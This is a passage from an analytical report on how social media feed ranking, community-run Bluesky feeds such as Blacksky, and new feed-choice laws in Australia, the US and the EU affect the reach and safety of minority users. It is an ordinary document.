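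On average, the rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and on Reddit by 0.20 (about 11%), but increased it on X by 0.32 (about 11%). Stray doesn't know why the platforms differed. Stafford speculates that X's own ranking had become so infuriating that people welcomed a break from it. If so, it's odd that Diverse Approval, which replaced political posts with ones both parties were supposed to like, reduced time on X by half a minute.

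Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both inserted posts from accounts that users didn't follow, and Stray and colleagues suggest that users may have lost posts they valued. This can't be the whole explanation, since Diverse Approval also inserted strangers' posts and did no detectable harm. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic only reordered posts the platforms had already supplied, yet it reduced polarisation about as much as Add News did and didn't clearly make people's experience worse. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect network posts. Unlike the filter that hid toxic posts, the five rankings together had no detectable effect on wellbeing.

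About 35% of the participants, roughly 3,300 people, were not white. Polarisation fell by 0.026 SD among both white and non-white participants. Trust in other people rose more among non-white participants, by 0.11 SD compared with 0.04, but their time on X rose by 0.10 minutes a day, compared with 0.42 among white participants (p < 0.10 for the difference). A platform that adopted these rankings because they increased use might therefore be responding mostly to its white users. The researchers asked about six ethnic categories but combined all except white in this analysis, and they give no results by religion, sexuality or disability.

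### A veto for each side

Ranking a post by the lower of two groups' scores lets either group veto it, however small that group is. If a platform applied this rule to Muslims and everyone else, a low score from Muslims would keep a post ranked low even if they made up only 10% of users.

| Invented post | Muslims' rating | Others' rating | Average across all users | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
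| Joke about Muslims | 1 | 4 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Complaint about a landlord who refuses Muslim tenants | 5 | 2 | 2.3 | 2 |

Ranking by average rating would promote the joke. Bridging blocks it, which is an advantage for a small group. But the same rule lets the majority block the complaint, even though Muslims give it the highest possible rating. In the experiment, minorities didn't even have their own veto, because the two imagined judges were an average Republican and an average Democrat.

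Diverse Approval also removed any post it classed as political or social and replaced it with one from a shared pool of posts by sources such as news outlets, civil society groups, state governors and national legislators. A Black user could have seen a governor's statement in place of a cousin's post about being stopped by the police. From mid-November the pool excluded city and state politics, which would have left out a dispute over a new mosque or over sign-language interpreters in local schools.

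Challenging Stereotypes had a similar weakness. Its filters excluded "niche" posts, meaning those on specialised topics or of little relevance to a general American audience. The researchers also gave the language model examples of surprising posts, including "A Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African-Americans". Such a post might make a white Republican feel warmer towards Democrats, but a Black Democrat might learn from it that she has one fewer ally than she thought.

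The ranking that penalises toxic posts can demote justified anger. Its "moral outrage" score covers anger at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards, and its "alienation" score covers any statement framed as "us vs. them". Suppose a Dalit student describes how priests turned her family away from a temple. Her post is personal and well argued, so B is 0.40, but it is also angry, so P is 0.40 and T is 0.20. A friend's recipe has a B of 0.20 and no penalties. Uprank Bridging puts the temple post first. The ranking with penalties lowers the temple post's score to 0.10 and puts the recipe first.

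Moral outrage alone would rarely do this, because it can lower a post's score by at most 1/18, or about 0.06. But the researchers found that the scores for outrage, alienation and scapegoating were strongly correlated, and a classifier may also misclassify an angry post as toxic.

Stray and colleagues reply to such worries that their goal is "not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus" but to make conflict constructive. The formula partly supports them, since it rewards personal stories, and first-hand accounts of discrimination are often personal stories. But their measure of success can't show whether people feel warmer towards the other party because they understand it better or because they hear less about the harm its policies do. The researchers recorded 196 million items that participants saw, so they could check whether posts about racism had dropped further than equally heated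 posts about, say, taxes.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bluesky experiment intended to limit the influence of a small number of extreme users. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans were randomly assigned to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed. The diversified extremity feed gave a lower rank to posts by people who post unusually often, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

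According to MediaCat's *Study*, almost a quarter of posts on Bluesky contained political language and about 6% were toxic. Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based feed. It also gave them a more accurate idea of how unacceptable other users found toxic posts. After the election, they enjoyed Bluesky more.

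These results don't show whether people would choose the diversified feed. Participants had to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so few could stop using the feed if it bored them. Bluesky's users also lean left, and Northwestern University gives no results by race, religion, sexuality or disability.

Ranking very frequent posters lower could help a minority group. If a few accounts produce much of the abuse the group receives, fewer people would see their posts. The rule would also correct the chronological feed's bias towards people who post constantly. But people who post often aren't necessarily extreme. During a series of immigration raids, one volunteer might post 40 warnings a day for a whole neighbourhood, and the rule would hide her warnings from the people who need them.

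The reduction in outrage is also hard to judge. Some of the anger after the election presumably came from people who feared for their own rights, such as immigrants and trans people. The published percentages combine their posts with all other outrage, so a fall could mean less abuse, less protest or both.

In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, William Brady, who led the study, answers that the feed involves no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evens out the influence of different users. This fits the rule about frequent posters but not the rest of the feed as Northwestern University describes it, because deciding which posts are toxic or constructive means judging their content.

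Two of the experts who reviewed the study's plans for *Nature* doubted that the feed's earlier name, "representative diversification", was accurate, and one suggested presenting it as a feed intended to depolarise. In the planned feed, at least a quarter of partisan posts would have come from the other party. A trans Democrat might therefore have seen more posts in favour of restricting her healthcare. According to Kellogg Insight, the feed that Brady's team eventually tested did not select for a range of political views.

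All three feeds also left out posts that the researchers' software classed as hate speech. This presumably spared participants some abuse, but it means the experiment can't show how the feeds would have handled such posts. Comparing the feeds also can't reveal posts that the software removed by mistake, since they were missing from all three.

### Letting users set the weights

With both bridging and diversified extremity, designers decide what a feed should promote. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) presents a ranking method that lets users decide. Some of the team also worked on the study that found X amplified posts at odds with users' values.

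The system used 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, power and equality. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it supported each value. Users could set a weight for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The system then added up the weighted scores, much as X adds up its weighted predictions. Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, tradition 0.5 and power −1. A post that scores 4 for caring, 2 for tradition and 1 for power gets 4 + 1 − 1 = 4.

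The researchers first tested whether 141 X users could tell X's ranking of their feed from one based on a value they held strongly. Shown both versions without labels, people identified the value-based one 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In a second study, 250 people chose how much weight to give each value. Those who changed one value recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one recognised it 62% of the time.

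Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the new order of posts with X's for 47 people who could adjust all 19 values. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts were in the same order in both feeds. X's feeds emphasised pleasure and novelty most, while the users' settings especially increased posts about caring, equality and other concerns beyond oneself.

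Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because shuffling the posts at random would also give a figure near 0. The correlation shows that a feed ranked by values is very different from X's, but not that it is better. The researchers asked people to recognise their feeds in a single session and didn't test whether people would keep using the feeds.

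This approach is attractive for marginalised users because they don't have to accept a platform's idea of what is constructive. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that platforms' central rules have misclassified minorities' posts about racism as hate speech. A user who sets her own weights could give equality more weight without changing the weight on anger.

But values don't identify communities. The model scores a post on its text, images and links, not its author, so "we must protect our own people" could get the same scores whether it came from a synagogue after an attack or from white nationalists. A Hindu and a Muslim who both raise the weight on tradition may want entirely different posts. The researchers also warn that language models may favour Western values, and tested the system only in the United States.

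Other people's settings would also affect minority users. Someone who set tolerance and equality to −1 would see fewer posts about discrimination. The people writing those posts might be glad to lose a reader who would only have jeered at them, but they could also lose someone they wanted to reach, such as an employer who had never thought about the subject.

To stop people from muting opposing values completely, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far each user's feed can differ from those of the wider population. This could preserve some of a minority's reach among people who would otherwise never hear from it. But people with unusual needs would be the first to hit the limits. If a platform set the cap at a level that 95% of users stay below, it might rarely affect a straight user but might stop a trans teenager from getting the feed she needs.

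### What the surveys asked

These projects measured politics in far more detail than belonging or reach. Milli and colleagues asked how each tweet made people feel about the left and the right. Brady and colleagues asked about partisan hostility, social norms, voting and enjoyment of the platform. They also asked how willing people were to sign a petition or join a protest. The answers could show whether a calmer feed discourages activism, but Northwestern University doesn't report them. They didn't ask whether people felt they belonged to a community.

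Stray and colleagues asked whether people had recently had "a meaningful connection with others" on each platform. They had planned to report the answers as a separate outcome, but combined them into an index with questions about learning something useful, having a bad experience and seeing content that was bad for the world. The small fall in that index could mean people lost touch with their friends, or only that they read more bad news.

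None of these experiments could measure how a new ranking would change an author's reach. A few thousand participants are a tiny part of most authors' audiences, so a post would lose hardly any views even if it fell to the bottom of all their feeds. If a platform changed everyone's feed, the loss could grow as people shared the post. Stray and colleagues expect such network effects to be beneficial, because less polarised people share fewer polarising posts. But the Dalit student's account of the temple might count as polarising too. If the new ranking cut sharing of that account by a fifth at each step, the cuts would compound, and only about half as many people would share it at the third step.

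## Blacksky and other feeds that users control

On X, Facebook and TikTok, only the company can change how everyone's feed works. Bluesky, a service for short posts that resembles the old Twitter, lets anyone publish a feed and lets users choose which ones to read. A minority can therefore build a feed for itself without persuading a company that the average user will benefit. Black users have done this with Blacksky, which began in 2023 as a single feed and now has its own app, servers and moderators.

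### How anyone can publish a feed

A custom feed runs on a server outside Bluesky. The server selects posts from the public stream of new posts and puts them in order. When a subscriber opens the feed, Bluesky's app fetches the list from the server and displays those posts. Bluesky's default feed is chronological, according to *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024), but users can add others and switch between them.

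*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports that people had made over 40,000 custom feeds by 2024, and there are now more than 100,000. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of them and interviewed 24 people who run feeds and two who make tools for building them. Most of the 24 used such a tool to include any post that matched a list of keywords or hashtags. Some listed approved accounts instead.

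A community's feed can select posts by the words in them or by who wrote them. A feed that collects every post containing "sign language" would miss a deaf woman's holiday photos and might include a stranger's joke about deaf people. A feed built from a list of deaf users' accounts would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to decide who goes on the list.

### Strangers from a chosen community

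Rudy Fraser, a technologist and community organiser, launched Blacksky in May 2023. It mainly collects posts from a list of members. According to Blacksky's instructions, a user joins by posting once with the hashtag #AddToBlacksky, and all her later posts go into the feed until she posts #RemoveFromBlacksky. The posts don't have to be about race. The main feed is chronological, though moderators and automated filters remove some posts.

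Blacksky falls between network posts and recommended posts. It shows a reader posts from people she doesn't follow, as TikTok's For You page does, but she has chosen the community they come from, and the feed doesn't pick posts by predicting what will hold her attention. The closest equivalent is a Facebook group, except that everything in the feed is an ordinary Bluesky post, which the author's followers also see.

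This helps with both of the needs that conflict on other platforms. Every post in a community feed could come from a user's own minority, even if she had just joined Bluesky and followed nobody. She could also keep up with her friends through her Following feed.

A chronological feed becomes less useful as a community grows. The feed had 1,807 members within a few months, according to Fraser's 2023 blog post *Blacksky*. If each had posted twice a day, someone who read 35 posts in a visit would have seen about 14 minutes of the community's conversation. Fraser therefore added narrower feeds, including French and Portuguese versions and one called Trending, which ordered posts by when they received their 12th like.

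That rule limits the advantage of being popular, because a post with 5,000 likes ranks no higher than one with 12. But newcomers whose posts never get 12 likes won't appear in Trending at all. They have a better chance of being seen in the main feed, though Fraser later made Trending the default for new users of Blacksky's own app.

### Keeping out hostile viewers

A feed that helps Black users find one another also makes them easier for racists to find. Fraser wrote that members received "a clear and disproportionate amount of harassment", though he gave no figures. On 4 July 2023 someone added himself to the feed with a transphobic joke, and Fraser found that the account had been attacking Black trans women who had recently posted there. He removed the account and stopped it from viewing the feed.

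Other feeds, including one called Jewsky, adopted similar bans. A person banned from Blacksky sees a single notice in place of the feed, according to Blacksky's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This directly addresses hostile visibility because it restricts the viewer rather than the post. But it works only after someone has identified the harasser. The posts also stay public, so they could presumably open another account or go straight to a member's profile.

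Joining can expose people. Blacksky's *Curating Your Experience* recommends that new members delete the post with the joining hashtag, because anyone can search for it. In 2023 Fraser wrote that many members didn't always know he had added them. Membership may reveal little about most Black users that their photos and posts don't, but a feed for trans people that worked the same way could out someone. Fraser kept the member list private for safety, although anyone who can see the feed can collect names from it.

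Fraser, in *Social media's next evolution*, also describes moderation software that checks every new post, username and profile for anti-Black slurs and alerts a team of ten volunteers. The team can label posts as anti-Black harassment or as misogynoir (hatred of Black women). Anyone on Bluesky can subscribe to these labels and choose whether each type of post carries a warning or is hidden. A user who wants to know about threats can therefore keep them visible, which the filter in the American experiment on toxic posts didn't allow.

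Blacksky also publishes the Green List, which lets people block all the accounts on it at once. Fraser first compiled it in June 2023 from users who had blocked unusually many Black people. He deleted it after some of them apologised and said they had been overzealous in trying to avoid an alleged serial harasser, but he later revived it. Community blocking affects the visibility of more than 90% of content on Bluesky, according to a study summarised by Queen Mary University of London, so someone added to a popular list by mistake could lose many readers.

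### Deciding who belongs

A feed based on identity needs a way to decide who has that identity. Fraser wrote in 2023 that he didn't want to be a gatekeeper for all Black people. At the time, anyone, including white people, could use a hashtag to add a single post to the feed. He argued that most Black people don't want separate online spaces, and that Bluesky suited them because they could have their own feed without leaving the wider conversation.

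The rules are now stricter. In its guidelines, Blacksky (2025) reserves the main feed and accounts on its platform for Black people, so that they needn't perform for other audiences or explain themselves. The guidelines define Black broadly, including people of mixed race who identify as Black. Moderators assume good faith but investigate reports of "digital blackface", or pretending to be Black. Okereke said on Mastodon that the feed's owner also looks at the accounts of people who ask to join.

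The penalty for digital blackface is a permanent ban without appeal, while most other decisions go to a second moderator if the user objects. Decisions about identity seem to need an appeal more than most, because mistakes can be easy to make and very hurtful. A light-skinned woman with one Black parent could lose her account because other users doubted her, and she would have no formal way to answer them. But an appeal might require members to prove their race, which would be unpleasant for everyone and might put their privacy at risk.

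Blacksky drew up the guidelines with input from 645 people through its People's Assembly, an online process in which members propose and vote on policies. This gave users far more say than Instagram's users had over recommended video. But the participants were a tiny part of the community, and people with time to take part may want different things from those who only read the feed.

### Posts that outsiders can't see

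Members asked for a way to post without the whole network watching, and in July 2026 Blacksky introduced posts that only its own community can view. This should reduce visibility to hostile users more than banning them from viewing the feed does. But people outside the community can't discover these posts, so members must choose between safety and reach each time they post.

Bluesky's moderators can't see Blacksky-only posts, so Blacksky has to check them alone. *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts*, a proposal that Blacksky put to its members in early 2026, estimated that members upload about 100,000 images and videos a month. The options were machine learning, ten to fifteen volunteer "peer moderators", or both. If the volunteers checked everything, each would review about 220 to 330 items a day, some of them traumatic.

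Under the proposal, a report from a peer moderator would label a post immediately, and its author could appeal afterwards. This would deal with abuse quickly, but one volunteer's misjudgement would take effect before anyone else reviewed it. Software would spare people some of the worst images but might repeat the errors of the toxicity classifiers. Blacksky planned to publish how often its moderators reversed the software's labels, which would be more useful to a minority than a single accuracy figure for everyone.

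### Servers, money and size

Most custom feeds depend completely on Bluesky, but Blacksky has built replacements for much of Bluesky's infrastructure. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which splits a social network into parts that different organisations can run. Data servers hold people's accounts, relays collect posts from all the servers, and apps display them. Blacksky runs all three. Its relay keeps a copy of the public data from every known account, and people can move their accounts to its data servers without losing their followers.

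This independence has already been useful. When an attack disrupted Bluesky in 2026, Blacksky kept working and received a surge of requests to move accounts, according to TechCrunch reports collected on Blacksky's blog. But its members still talk mostly to people on Bluesky. In 2024, Bluesky's own servers held 98.9% of users' data, a figure that Zhou and colleagues cite.

According to its documentation, Blacksky also automatically removes from its feed any post that Bluesky's automated system has labelled. Fraser complained in 2023 that this system marked pictures of women in bikinis as suggestive but missed comparable pictures of men. If that is still true, Blacksky, which promises to protect Black women, would remove more of their posts than men's.

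Blacksky receives $6,158 a month in contributions towards a goal of $7,500, according to Open Collective's *Blacksky Algorithms*. These contributions come to about $74,000 a year, probably not enough to pay one experienced software engineer in the United States. Subscriptions start at $7 a month, so at most about 880 people can be paying. Bluesky once gave the project $1,000, and the Mozilla Foundation has made Fraser a fellow to develop restricted posts that other communities could also use.

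It is unclear how many people Blacksky serves. Rando (2026), in *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky. Here's the Difference*, reports more than 3 million community members, which would equal one for every 15 Bluesky accounts. However, Blacksky told readers of New_ Public that an earlier total of 2 million referred to users of its feeds and moderation service, which could include people of any race who had opened a feed once. A Bloomberg article quoted by Blacksky gives an older figure of 350,000 active visitors a month, which is probably a better guide to regular use.

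None of these figures measures whether members feel less lonely, reply to one another more or receive less abuse than they would elsewhere. Many chose Blacksky because they wanted a community, so even a survey showing that they were happier than other Black users of Bluesky wouldn't prove that the feed was responsible.

### Finding a feed and keeping it going

Blacksky is very unusual among custom feeds. In the data that Zhou and colleagues collected in January 2026, 44% of custom feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median was 3 likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Bluesky doesn't publish who views a feed, so the researchers used likes in place of subscriber counts and couldn't measure how long people keep using a feed.

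A feed with few likes can still be useful. One that connects eight people with the same rare illness may be worth more to them than a much more popular feed. But in 79% of feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked or replied to any of its recent posts. People may still read some of these feeds without liking or replying, but many are probably abandoned.

Posts in feeds whose creators also posted there received a median of about 12 likes, replies and reposts, compared with fewer than 2 in other feeds. Active creators may make a community more active, but they may also choose livelier subjects, and the reactions could have come from people who saw the posts outside the feed. The interviews suggest that creators' efforts matter. One woman who ran a feed for fans of a game had sent thousands of messages promoting it, and admitted that she couldn't keep this up.

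She had to do this because Bluesky does little to help people find feeds. New users often don't know that custom feeds exist, and one creator complained that the app's list still showed the same English-language feeds as two years earlier, many of them about the United States. A Dalit user in Kerala might never learn that someone had made a feed for her. Newcomers can also use starter packs, which are lists of accounts to follow with one click. These produced 20% to 40% of daily follows during the busiest periods of migration to Bluesky, according to Lancaster University's *'Starter packs' have played a central role in Bluesky's rapid growth*.

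Nearly everyone who runs a feed is unpaid, and many also rely on someone else's unpaid work. The developer of one of the main tools, which hosts thousands of feeds, had about 150 donors, whose donations no longer covered server costs. If he stopped, communities that had never heard of him could lose their feeds. One creator earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from advertisements in a large news feed, but a support group for torture survivors would have a much smaller audience and good reasons to refuse advertisers.

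Subscribers also have little protection against the person who runs a feed. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another pointed out that he could sell his feed without anyone noticing. A feed that trans people trusted could likewise pass to someone who wanted to watch or provoke them. Publishing a feed's rules would help subscribers notice a change, but it would also show spammers which words to use.

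Other minorities are nevertheless following Blacksky's example. Northsky is building a similar service for LGBTQ+ and Two-Spirit people (a term used by some Indigenous North Americans), and Rando mentions Latinsky as another place to hold an account. Research hasn't kept up with these services. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 creators who ran feeds on subjects such as art, games, science and news, but didn't break down the results by race, sexuality or disability.

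While the paper was being finished, a personalised feed called For You became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. So even when people can choose a feed run by a community, many want one that learns what they like. Users can pin both, but a community feed has to compete for their time with one that requires no effort from the community.

### Describing a feed in ordinary language

Someone who can't find a suitable feed could ask a language model to make one. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Princeton University that does this for Bluesky. A user might ask for news about disability rights in Europe, with personal stories and no arguments about whether benefits are too generous. Instagram's controls let people choose topics, but Bonsai also lets them describe the tone and attitude they want.

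Bonsai then works in four stages. First, a language model turns the request into a list of sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds, and a list of things to include or avoid. The user can edit both. Next, the system collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days. The model then scores every post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the request, and the system drops those that score 0.

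Finally, Bonsai ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, where

popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

It combines the three lists with a weighted Borda count, which gives a post points for its place in each list. Suppose a guide to a new benefit is more relevant than a joke, but the joke is newer and more popular. With two posts, first place in a list earns one point and second place earns none. If the three lists have equal weight, the joke wins by 2 points to 1. If the user gives relevance three times the weight of each of the others, the guide wins by 3 to 2. The joke would get no extra points for having a million likes, because only its place in each list counts.

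The user's own clicks don't affect the ranking. One tester enjoyed being able to like or reply to a post without worrying about what she would see next. This would also help the woman who replies to correct a falsehood about her religion. But other people's replies count towards popularity, so a post that attracts a furious argument could still rise in her feed if she gave popularity a high weight.

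Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai in the summer of 2025 for a median of 11 days. Fourteen were academics and eleven lived in the United States. They made 36 feeds, of which 20 combined several topics and 15 excluded something, such as American politics or posts designed to cause outrage. Four users put real effort into improving their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were happy with few changes. Six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or made a different one.

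Some of those disappointments concerned people more than topics. One tester asked for accounts that were local or that his contacts followed, but Bonsai had no location data and couldn't search for accounts through his contacts. Another tried to recreate her Following feed and then went back to the original, because the posts she cared about most came from accounts she already followed. A lonely gay teenager who asks for other gay people in his town might have the same problem as the first tester. Bonsai can use an existing community feed as a source, but it can't create a community where there isn't one.

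The system also makes mistakes. Seven people checked a sample of posts against users' requests and judged 70% relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% the kind the user had asked not to see. At that last rate, a feed of 35 posts would include two or three unwanted ones. This is a small annoyance for someone who dislikes football, but it could spoil the feed for someone trying to avoid racial abuse. The study doesn't report errors or satisfaction for any marginalised group.

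Running a large language model on every post is expensive, and El Malki and colleagues don't expect a big platform to adopt Bonsai in this form. A cheaper version might use the model only to interpret requests. With either version, users would still find it hard to say exactly what they want. One tester was pleased to see colleagues' research without their political posts. If a Black user made the same request after a tiring week, the model would have to classify a friend's account of being stopped by the police as either politics or news about the friend.

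## Laws that give users a feed without personalised ranking

Bluesky users can replace the default feed with one run by their own community, while Instagram and TikTok users can choose only from the alternatives the company offers. Several governments now require companies to offer an alternative, but their laws differ in what they limit.

| Law | Who is covered | Default feed | Posts from followed accounts |
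|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (passed November 2026) | Users over 16 | Whichever the user picks when notified | The alternative feed shows only these, in an order still to be settled |
| New York and California | Under-18s | Not personalised, unless a parent consents | Allowed, but not ranked by the user's behaviour |
| European Union | All users of the largest platforms | Personalised, unless the user switches | Allowed but not required |

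Australia's option restricts which accounts the posts come from, while the other laws restrict what information about the user the platform may use to choose posts. A feed of friends' posts ranked by predicted clicks would fit the Australian government's description but not the other laws. A list of the country's most popular videos would fit the other laws but not the Australian description.

### Australia's choice of default

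In September, the Australian government announced a plan to make platforms notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed (Prime Minister of Australia, *My Feed, My Way*, 2026). The options will be personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. The plan excludes children under 16 because Australia has barred them from having social media accounts since December 2025.

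The plan is often described as making algorithms opt-in, as in Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026). The Greens proposed an opt-in default in April, according to their *Greens to take on big tech as Government’s social media ban fails* (2026). But The Nightly's *Social media laws* reported that the communications minister, Anika Wells, ruled this out. The government's announcement doesn't specify which feed people will get if they dismiss the notification, as many probably will.

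Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, though they expected it to provoke a fiercer backlash from platforms. Rashina Hoda, a professor of software engineering at Monash University, told Pearlman she was concerned that few people would opt out, because social media encourages "inertia". The draft law did provide for recurring prompts, according to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*.

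Parliament passed the law on 25 November, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). A company that breaches the law could face a fine of A$109.2 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A late deal with the Greens gave individuals a right to sue, which might help people whose complaints a regulator overlooks.

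Australia's online safety vote hasn't changed anyone's feed yet. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the vote gave the minister power to decide which services must offer a choice of feed and how the controls work, and the wider law has a 12-month transition. GeekRadar also notes that choosing followed accounts doesn't determine the order of their posts. If platforms could still rank these posts by predicted engagement, a bias like the one Agan and colleagues found among Facebook friends' posts could remain after users opt out.

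Two options may also be too few for someone who wants to keep up with her friends and meet a few new people from her own minority. The September draft of the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) would have allowed finer choices by letting the minister require "user empowerment tools", including control over the kind of content a platform recommends. However, these tools manage how features work for the person using them, so a trans woman couldn't use them to stop a platform from recommending her posts to strangers. They therefore offer little protection from hostile viewers.

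If many people opted out, creators would also lose reach. Suppose a deaf creator gets 80% of her views from people who don't follow her. If 30% of those viewers switched to followed accounts only, she would lose 24% of her views. She might be glad to lose some of those viewers, but she couldn't choose which ones.

### What Australia counts as harm

The new law also requires platforms to protect users from harmful material. The September draft listed hostility towards women and gender equality among the things harmful to children, but had no equivalent entry for race, religion, sexuality or disability. Its entries on threats, harassment and bullying would cover many attacks on individuals, but they might not cover a video arguing that Muslims don't belong in Australia.

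The draft would have let the minister add new kinds of harm to the list. Labor, the governing party, dropped this power in October, according to The Queenslander's *Algorithm changes set to pass after Labor backdown* (2026), so only Parliament can now extend the list. This could hurt minorities because a minister can't quickly add racist videos, but it could also protect them because a later minister can't declare videos about gender transition harmful.

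Platforms must assess the risks of their services every year. Under the draft, each assessment had to identify the people a risk might affect, which could prompt a company to consider minorities separately. But according to a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), there is little to suggest that the duty would in practice extend to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, which the European law covers. A platform might then have to consider whether its feed exposes Aboriginal users to threats, but not whether it hides their posts.

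The draft also shows how hard it is to define a recommendation. By its definition, a service had a "recommender feature" if it could select material using any information associated with a user's account. A list of followed accounts is such information, so even a chronological Following feed would seem to count. The draft required social media services to switch these features off for children under 16.

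### Parental consent in New York and California

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both signed in 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for anyone under 18. Broadly, these are feeds that select or prioritise posts using information about the user or the user's device. A platform can provide one to a minor only if a parent consents.

Both laws let minors see posts from accounts they have asked to follow, provided the platform doesn't order them by other information such as past clicks. Minors can still search. New York's law explicitly allows posts from groups that a user has joined, which protects a teenager's access to a support group whose members she hasn't befriended. A platform could show her these posts newest first, or add posts by strangers that it shows to everyone.

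The New York law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general, Letitia James, finalises the rules her office proposed in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law soon after it was signed, arguing that choosing which posts to show is speech protected by the US Constitution. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the feed restrictions because NetChoice hadn't shown that personalised feeds in general express a platform's own message. It did block a rule about hiding the number of likes. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own challenges that November, so the constitutional question remained open.

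California's restriction initially covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors. From January 2027, the statute requires platforms to make a reasonable effort to establish who is an adult, which affects adults as well as minors. An undocumented immigrant or a trans woman whose documents show a former name may have good reason not to upload identification, though platforms could use other methods to establish age.

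### The European option without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommendation system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The largest platforms have had to comply since August 2023, but they can keep the personalised version as the default.

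The European rule doesn't guarantee users a feed of posts from people they know. When TikTok introduced its version, it said that users who turned personalisation off would see videos popular where they live and around the world. Such a feed reflects majority tastes, as TipTop's random feed did in India. A Muslim user in Germany who turns off profiling might stop seeing a run of anti-Muslim videos but also lose videos of Ramadan recipes.

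Analysts told Pearlman that platforms had got round the European rule by making the non-personalised option hard to find, and The Next Web notes that platforms don't have to mention it. Some platforms also didn't save users' choice. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to a personalised feed after they had chosen another. Australia's plan is meant to avoid both problems by requiring a notification and a lasting default.

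### The chronological experiments of 2020

The largest published test of a chronological feed took place during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which randomly gave some consenting American adults a chronological feed for three months and left others with the usual ranking. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

People with the chronological feed used both apps less. On Facebook, participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the other group. On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%, so the chronological group spent about a ninth less time.

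On both apps, the chronological feed also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it showed them fewer uncivil posts, fewer slurs and more posts from moderate friends. A member of a minority might reasonably care more about seeing fewer slurs than about seeing more politics. The researchers found no significant effect of the chronological feed on polarisation, political knowledge or other political attitudes.

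In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, Iyer and Schroeder (2023) give several reasons not to read too much into this. Ravi Iyer worked on reducing Facebook's social harms for more than four years, so he knows the system well but has a long-standing view of what is wrong with it. He and Juliana Schroeder argue that short product changes rarely shift survey measures of stable attitudes. They cite an internal Facebook study, with a larger sample, in which even large changes to ranking had no measurable effect on wellbeing. They recommend also asking people about specific experiences, such as whether they had recently seen something hateful. The experiment could also have missed network effects.

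Iyer and Schroeder's objection that matters most for the new laws is that a chronological feed's performance depends on which posts go into it. They think a feed of only friends' original posts would perform very differently from one that also includes everything from Pages and groups. Suppose a user's friends write 5 posts a day, the Pages she follows publish 200 and her groups add another 200. If she reads the newest 40 posts on each visit, she will see a friend's post about once every two visits. If the feed contained only friends' posts, she could read all five in a minute.

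A friends-only feed would exclude a rare-illness group along with the Pages that post very often, which is a reason for laws not to require one. A platform could instead limit how many posts each account or group contributes, or give friends and groups separate feeds. Australia's option includes creators as well as friends, so if platforms order it by time, the accounts that post most could fill it.

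The experiment is also a poor guide to how much use would fall today. In 2020, strangers' posts were a much smaller part of Facebook and Instagram, so the test mainly changed the order of posts from accounts people already followed. Someone who now spends most of her Instagram time on Reels would lose most of what she watches if she chose to see only followed accounts. If recommendations had influenced whom she follows, as they did on X, switching would not undo that. The experiment mainly measured political outcomes, so it can't show whether users from small communities felt less lonely or kept in closer touch.

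### What people say they prefer

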